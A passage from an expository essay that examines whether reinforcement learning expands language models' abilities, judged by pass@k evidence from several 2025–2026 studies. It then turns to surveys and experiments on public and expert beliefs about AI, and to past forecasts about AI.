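Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems a model solves very rarely as solved.

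Reinforcement learning can make a model better at one problem and worse at another. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to 0.01 per cent.

| Attempts per problem | Base model's score | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
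| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it now almost never solves the harder problem, so more attempts barely help it. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts.

### What the experiment found

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion weights, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. Both versions of a model received the same prompt, with no worked examples.

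The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. One trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind at larger k.

The researchers also measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already have produced them. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ways of reasoning.

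Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, which in their view help a model find solutions it already has and narrow the range of problems it can solve. They suggested that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might do more. Others have concluded that reinforcement learning cannot lead beyond pretraining. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) write in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that if reinforcement learning only made models more reliable, the base model would limit what they could do, and developers should put their effort into pretraining and data instead.

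The claim that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities assumes that success within a fixed number of attempts is a good measure of ability, and that all other training runs will turn out like the ones studied. The claim is false for reinforcement learning in general, since AlphaGo Zero had no pretraining to draw on. For language models the question is open, and the answer depends heavily on how ability is measured.

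### Lucky guesses and long solutions

Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picks one blindly is right once in 1,000 tries, and the chance of at least one hit in 1,024 tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

Under pass@1,024, this person would score 64 per cent on the contest. A base model does better than blind guessing, but it may still get some answers right by luck, and a model whose answers vary more will do so more often.

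Yue and colleagues knew about this problem and read the models' reasoning on the hardest questions the models had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found sound reasoning at least once for five of the six hardest AIME problems the base model solved, and for four of the six the trained model solved. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing makes the mathematics scores at large k less trustworthy, but I don't think it fully explains the result.

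A more serious problem is that pass@k can miss a large improvement. If a task has eight steps that all have to go right, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3, it completes the task with probability 0.3⁸, or about seven times in 100,000. If the probability per step rises to 0.9, the model completes the task 43 per cent of the time.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 1,024 attempts |
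|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.007% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | practically 100% |
| 0.9 | 43% | practically 100% |

In practice, the model in the last row has an ability that the model in the first row lacks, although both can do every step. Someone using the weaker model would need about 15,000 attempts per success, and some way to recognise the right one. Pass@1,024 rises mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, when the model still fails almost every time, and barely changes between 0.5 and 0.9, when a user would notice the improvement.

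LeCun's formula for accumulating errors applies here too, but with a falling error rate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the idea on four unfamiliar systems of algebra, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Success on the longer expressions correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps (0.69 to 0.96), and the models solved some expressions they previously couldn't. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average reward and doesn't protect every skill.

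Wang and colleagues call this a new ability, but their standard is lenient, because they treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail. In their own example, the chance of getting each step of a five-step problem right rises from 30 to 70 per cent, which raises the chance of solving the whole problem from 0.24 per cent to 17 per cent. The weaker model would have had a 92 per cent chance of solving that problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a test that allowed that many would probably not count this as a new ability.

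### Combining old skills into new procedures

Nobody can be sure what was in an ordinary language model's pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on strings of letters and the rules for rewriting them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right single letter.

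The model could write only 256 tokens, too few to reduce the harder strings one rule at a time. On the 32 strings in the two hardest groups, the pretrained model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve strings of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that merge several steps, such as turning "bae" into "a" without writing "bc" in between. Its pretraining data included single steps but none of these shortcuts.

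A simpler method, training the model to imitate its own successful attempts, led to fewer valid shortcuts and many more invalid ones than reinforcement learning did. Imitation also copies any bad steps in a successful attempt, while reinforcement learning makes a step less likely if it appears mainly in failed attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to simplify logical circuits. They tested it on 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels, all too long to simplify step by step within the limit. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, while the same model before reinforcement learning rarely solved any within 1,024. In seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used a simplification that it had never seen and that training had never required.

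This is the clearest evidence of expansion, because the researchers could check every step. The test was somewhat artificial, though, because the starting models failed partly due to the token limit. With more tokens, they might have solved some of these problems the slow way.

Evidence from ordinary training is less clear. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, a 2025 study called ProRL reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling.

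### Tasks with several rounds of searching

A mathematics problem gives the model all the information at the start, but to answer a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", a model with a search tool has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. Repeating the first search many times won't find the nationality.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 200 questions, half of them of this kind, and tested it on 100 new ones, with 64 attempts each and up to five searches per attempt. The original model solved 77 of the 100 at least once, and the trained model solved 81. On a single attempt, the trained model was slightly worse, at 33.5 per cent against 36.3, and it did better only with more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions solved only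 73.

Only five questions became solvable, and one stopped being solvable. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, three became solvable and three were lost, so some turnover is to be expected anyway. Zhai and colleagues report an expansion of ability, but they also think the training mainly made the model more likely to use strategies it already used, especially in how it drew on what it had found.

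### A curriculum at the edge of ability

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing from problems on which all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a remedy in three steps:

1. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones it solved rarely or never.
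2. They trained it on 20 to 43 worked solutions, written by a teacher model, to problems near that edge.
3. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, then repeated the whole procedure twice.

In 538 cases across five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

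The result is encouraging, but I am cautious about it, partly because the teacher's solutions are a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues already thought could add abilities. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on those solutions. Some of the 538 problems were also probably solvable from the start, since a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a 28 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. The total after training was 350, which means that the trained models no longer solved 38 problems that the base models had solved.

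The counts don't always match the paper's scores either. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply that unsolved problems fell from 53 to 42, but the counts show a fall from 86 to 38. The two agree much better for Llama 3.1 8B, where 90 of 170 unsolved problems became solvable. So I trust the direction of the result more than the figure of 226.

### Less variety and lost problems

Models give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3 4B Base used an average of 15.6 different openings across 16 answers to the same problem. After reinforcement learning, that fell to 3.2, and the model consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem". The number of different final answers also fell, from 9.4 to 8.0.

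*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. In a training step, the model typically makes eight attempts at a problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 100 per cent. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256 further, but it still makes the model favour the solutions it finds most often. Because the model uses the same weights for all problems, it may also lose rare solutions to other problems.

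In the main experiment, which trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, nearly all the benefit came early. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, accuracy on one attempt at two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

That fall is the net result of gains and losses. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable, mostly early in training, while a larger number of other problems could no longer be solved. A falling average therefore doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, though it is still a loss for a developer who wants the model to solve a wide range of problems.

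The loss can be avoided. When the researchers concentrated training on problems with few or no successes, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four of their benchmarks. Their method penalises wrong answers even when every attempt in a group fails, so the model still learns from those groups. The largest gain was from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, or three more problems out of 30. The trade-off was a smaller improvement on single attempts, where at least one of the three methods they compared it with did better on each benchmark.

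### Finishing in time, and being right more often

Two papers from October 2026 examined where the gains on single attempts come from. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the models they started from, all of which could already write long chains of thought. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer before the tokens run out, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang calls the third part reach, and subtracts from it the problems lost in the same way.

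With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82 per cent of the change was in how often the models finished their answers. Many starting models had run out of tokens. On the problems where this made a difference at 4,000 tokens, giving the starting models 64,000 raised their average score from 44 to 80 per cent. The trained models had averaged 68 per cent within the 4,000-token limit. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

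Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model got more attempts in 121 of these cases and solved the problem within 56 tries in 87 of them. In most of the rest, the difference between the models disappeared when both answered again or was due to the form of the answer, and it remained after these checks in five of the 144 cases.

Two of those five belong to ProRL v2, which was trained for 3,000 steps and is the successor to the model in the ProRL study. This fits the view that long training can add something, but at ProRL v2's own limit of 8,000 tokens, all of its average gain in physics came from finishing more answers. Across the 16 models with known training lengths, longer training was only weakly associated with greater reach.

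The low figures may understate what reinforcement learning added. Most of the models had little or no physics in their reinforcement learning, so the physics tests measure transfer more than what the training taught directly, though reach was also small in mathematics. Yang's definition counts a problem as finishing or reliability if the starting model never solved it but left some attempts unfinished. In one check, such problems made up between a tenth and a third of the gain. A solution that the starting model finds once in 64 attempts also counts as old, even if the trained model finds it most of the time.

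Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how many of a trained model's choices account for its improvement. They had a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's. These replacements made up about 4 per cent of the text, or about 250 tokens in a typical answer. Accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3.

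Making the base model start with "Alright" was enough to produce about a third of the improvement. But making it write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the way the trained model checks its work, cut accuracy to 4.5 per cent. The trained model had evidently learned where a check is useful, which a simple rule could not reproduce.

With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61 per cent of the problems, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that the trained model's advantage disappears. The mixture of the two, which had to run both models for every token, solved 67.5 per cent. It was clearly ahead of the trained model and less certainly ahead of the base model. The trained model's choices can apparently be more useful than its own coverage suggests, although Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never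 have found.

### What "new" means, and what follows for general AI

A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so even an untrained network would eventually write any given proof, though it would need far more attempts than anyone could make. By the strictest definition, then, no ability is ever new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only realistic numbers of attempts. Whether an ability counts as new then depends on whether the limit is 8, 128 or 1,024 attempts, how long each attempt may be, and whether reliably combining old steps counts. I think it should, since most of what people call learning a new skill is also combining things they could already do. By that standard, reinforcement learning has produced new abilities in controlled experiments, while in ordinary training it has mostly improved reliability.

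The evidence on longer training is mixed. ProRL reported gains, Chen and colleagues saw coverage shrink, and Yang found almost no relation. All three studied fairly small models with public weights, and none tested what happens when a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested it did for Grok 4.

The base model matters under every definition of a new ability. In the experiment with strings of letters, the shortcuts emerged reliably only when pretraining had included chains of reductions. Scattering a similar share of reductions through the data worked much less well. If a model never succeeds and has no useful parts to combine, it can learn little from reward alone.

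If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, then pretraining, or imitation of a stronger model, determines which problems it can solve at all. That would limit one stage of training, and developers could still improve the others. Reinforcement learning could also still produce large practical gains, because a job with hundreds of steps requires reliability at each one, and reliability may be most of the difference between a model that can do such a job and one that can't.

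If reinforcement learning can also build new procedures from old ones, developers can use it to go beyond what the base model could do in practice. How far this leads is unknown. The model still has to succeed sometimes, at least on easier versions of a task, and developers have to be able to score the results.

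## What people believe about AI and how it affects their judgement

Few people outside the field follow disputes about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Most have a much simpler picture of how chatbots work, and surveys show that this picture is often wrong. It is harder to tell whether it affects what they expect AI to be able to do.

### How people think a chatbot answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog analysis of the full dataset, gives the possible answers to a question about what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt:

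| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| Following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The survey counted the second answer as correct. Nearly half of respondents picked the same wrong answer, so they weren't choosing at random, but the share who answered correctly was within the survey's 3.2-point margin of error of the 25 per cent expected from random choice among four answers. Regular users did no better, with 27 per cent correct and 44 per cent choosing the database. Asked how AI learns to write, 39 per cent knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent thought that "programmers wrote down rules for how to write".

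The correct answer is also the starting point of the parrot claim, so someone can answer correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what AI can do. The database answer is partly true, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, although they don't copy out an exact answer from it. According to the blog analysis, people who picture a database may trust chatbots too much. They might equally conclude that a chatbot can't solve a problem nobody has solved before, and the poll doesn't show which.

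Newer polls mostly measure familiarity. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34 per cent of Americans, and 41 per cent of daily AI users, could correctly identify "LLM" as short for "large language model". In February, 48 per cent of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, compared with 26 per cent in December 2022, when the question began with a short definition of AI. Pew also asked what type of AI first came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of adults in the same survey used chatbots to search for information, which may be one reason why so many people think of chatbots as a kind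 of search engine.

People's mistaken ideas about how AI works can change. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained a small language model, and 162 of them explained before and after why such models sometimes write nonsense. Mentions of mistaken explanations, such as that the model "searches the web", fell from 37 to 10, while mentions of the training data as a cause rose from 20 to 62.

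### Jobs that seem to need a mind

Many people's doubts about AI concern subjective experience rather than tokens or databases. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pain. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. No majority of the researchers thought so for any task in the survey.

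The median estimate of the chance that AI already had such experience was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among researchers. Someone who believes that a judge needs feelings, and that machines will never have any, can validly conclude that no machine will ever do a judge's work. The first premise is weak, because a system might reach the same verdicts and give the same reasons without feeling anything. Dreksler and colleagues recorded these beliefs but did not test whether people combine them in this way.

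In an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens in the early summer of 2026, three-quarters considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions, although a majority agreed that it would open up new possibilities (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*).

The two groups also disagree about whether AI models can be creative. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Chenghua Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public. Among the public, 74 per cent firmly believed that models can't be creative, compared with 32 per cent of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the sample wasn't representative. They suggest that practitioners may be using a different definition, under which producing new ideas is enough, without intention. If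 so, the two groups could answer differently even if they agreed about what models can do.

### Experiments on how AI is described

Researchers need an experiment, not just a survey, to show whether a belief about the technology causes a belief about its limits. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video explained how language models produce text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

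| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings, and did so again nine months later with 604 new participants. The machine video is more relevant to people who dismiss AI because it told viewers how the technology works. It did not reliably lower their ratings, but in the second experiment it made them less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. So explaining how a system works can make users more careful without persuading them that it can't reason.

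In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in versions that differed only in wording. In one version about language models, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions that included whether, in 10 to 20 years, AI would manage treatment at least as well as human doctors.

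The human-like wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including the one about doctors' competence. The result was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers. With 815 people in the analysis, Hou and colleagues may have missed a small effect, and a single session can't show how years of such language might affect people.

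A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed about the same. The Bayes factor for that last result was about seven, meaning the data were about seven times as probable if the articles had no effect on those views as if they had one. People can evidently become more worried about AI without expecting it to be more capable.

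The two experiments are compatible, because Chen and colleagues changed the message itself and Hou and colleagues changed only its style. But neither asked about general AI, and the closest they came was doctors and teachers. Neither experiment taught people one of the nine claims, such as the claim that errors must multiply, and then measured what they expected of AI. So there is no direct evidence that such claims cause people to dismiss general AI. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already dislike AI have a reason to repeat slogans that belittle it. A better test would give one group the true part of a claim and another group the same text plus the supposed limit, then ask both how likely AI is to do most intellectual work by a certain date.

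### An article in The Atlantic

Some writers make the inference in print. On 6 June 2025 The Atlantic published "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works" by Tyler Austin Harper. The blog post *ai and the man behind the curtain* quotes the article's description of language models as "impressive probability gadgets" that write by making informed guesses about the next word. Harper complained that people fail to grasp that these systems do not think or feel. The effect of the companion video suggests this worry has some basis. But Harper also wrote that language models cannot and will not understand anything, which is a claim about every future model.

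Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument in 2026 and called the article "highbrow misinformation". Joseph Heath coined the term for statements about climate change that are rarely technically false but mislead educated readers. Piper first argued that training continues long after the next-token prediction stage. A chat model can also write deliberately surprising text on request, which is hard to explain if it can only produce the most likely continuation.

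Piper's second argument was about results. Claude Code had installed GPT-2 on Piper's laptop within five minutes, while in another window Claude was modifying a video game. When the game crashed, Claude found the screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it. Harper had been promoting the article as rebutting the claim that AI will soon transform employment, and Piper objected that observations about what words like "smart" mean can't settle whether it will.

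The best answer to Piper came from a commenter, who wrote that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage and that fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities. This is right about the procedure, so Piper went too far in calling Harper's description false. But reinforcement learning changes what "predictor" means. A base model's probabilities estimate how existing text continues, whereas after reinforcement learning they are the probabilities with which a policy acts, and there need not be any existing text for it to predict. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* accepts the commenter's point but denies that it implies a limit.

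The same reader made a better objection by asking where the flood of new software is if AI is so good at writing it. Anyone can check this by looking for the software, without a theory of what prediction is. Another reader agreed with Piper about the parrots but warned against concluding instead that superintelligence must be five or ten years away. Piper also wrote that there are reasons to expect small effects on jobs as well as large ones.

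### Publishers' rules

The same ideas also appear in AI policies. Lin compared six misconceptions with the policies that the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA) had in force in April 2026.

| Misconception | Related policy statement | What Lin would ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | APS: they can write content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" | Which tools did the system use, and how did someone check the result? |
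| They are the average of the internet | SAGE and APS: training that stops at a certain date can leave gaps in a model's knowledge | Does this product also look up current information? |
| They only memorise | SAGE and APS: a model may reproduce substantial text from other sources | Is the text nearly identical, or did the model borrow ideas without credit? |
| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | APA: the organisation running the AI will probably have access to what people enter | Where does the product store the data, and who can read it? |
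| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | None | – |
| They think like people, or understand nothing | SAGE and APS: they are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" | Which tasks does this mean, and how reliable is the system at them? |

Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. The APS statement about plausibility is true and describes only what models can do. The APA's warning lacks detail, but it is sensible advice for anyone about to paste confidential data into a chatbot. The gaps in a model's knowledge have little to do with averages. The last row is the clearest error, because it states a general inability as fact without naming a task that could test it. Publishers can still have good reasons to make authors check and disclose what a model wrote, and those reasons don't depend on any theory of machine thought.

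### What experts doubt

Many people who understand the technology well also doubt that it will lead to general AI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence.

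The survey result is evidence that the doubts are not just a layman's mistake, but its meaning depends on how respondents understood "current AI approaches". The phrase could mean larger base models, or it could include reinforcement learning, search and tools. Someone who expects general AI to come from a new method within ten years could give the same answer as someone who expects it never to come. We also can't tell from the result how many of the 76 per cent relied on a sound argument and how many on one of the nine claims.

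Other surveys ask experts when they expect advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The survey defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is more than general AI requires. When Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the median date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Experts know more than the public about how the systems work, but they have no track record of predicting general AI, and answers this sensitive to wording can't be very precise. Experts also disagree widely. The same paper describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave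 an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent.

People can doubt advanced AI without misunderstanding how it works. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that people should not think of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print and internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered. Someone can accept everything known about post-training and internal representations and still find this description more useful. It would become less convincing if models regularly discovered things that nobody had written down. But no result could change the mind of someone who answers each new success by repeating that the system only predicts words.

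### Predictions that have come due

Sceptics and enthusiasts have both made predictions specific enough to check. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn a fact only if some text states it, but a model can infer this one from many sentences about trays, carts and trains. The interview had put the example online, so GPT-4 may have learned the answer from there, but "never" was still wrong. GPT-3.5's trouble with transparent bags does show that the gaps in physical common sense were real.

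Two months after that interview, Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. The headline failed as a forecast about progress. METR's time horizons, for example, grew from seconds for that year's models to hours by early 2026. The article argued more narrowly that larger networks would remain unreliable and untruthful, and recommended combining them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Models still make things up, and Marcus counts the code interpreters and proof checkers that many systems now use as support for his view. But nobody can judge whether a metaphor like "a wall" was right unless it is tied to a measure and a date.

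Marcus opened the article with a prediction that had proved too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Networks became good at detecting certain diseases in scans, but radiologists also choose examinations, compare scans with a patient's history and talk to other doctors. Hospitals were still training and hiring them after the five years had passed. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Another company, Waymo, was the first to offer driverless taxis, in a few carefully mapped areas.

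These predictions are well known partly because they were so clearly wrong, so we can't use them to judge which side is usually right. They do show that a true statement about the technology, or an impressive early result, is a poor basis for confidently predicting a date.

### Four fallacies of optimism

Melanie Mitchell described the enthusiasts' side of the problem in the 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", which names four fallacies.

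The first mistake is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's brother, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Hinton reasoned this way when he forecast that models able to read scans would replace the people who read them. The objection is weaker for current language models than for a chess program, because one language model can write software, solve contest problems and translate letters. It still applies to anyone who infers from a model's high score in mathematics that it can manage a hospital ward.

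People also assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine. Driving feels easier than chess, but a driver constantly deals with situations no one listed in advance, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, more than twenty years before anyone could take a driverless taxi.

Mitchell's third fallacy concerns misleading names. Researchers call a test "reading comprehension" and then report that a program has exceeded human performance at it, when the program has only done well on one set of questions. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. Hou and colleagues found evidence that human-like wording has little immediate effect on the public, but they did not test researchers, who use these labels every day and may be more inclined to forget what a benchmark measures.

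The last fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain and could therefore run on a computer without a body. Calling this a fallacy is more disputable than it is for the other three, because the question is still open. Some psychologists think that even abstract thought depends on having a body, but if a body were necessary for all advanced thought, a language model should not have been able to solve the unit distance problem. Physical experience may still matter for other work, such as nursing or repairing a roof, and critics who think so can name the tasks they expect a model without a body to fail.
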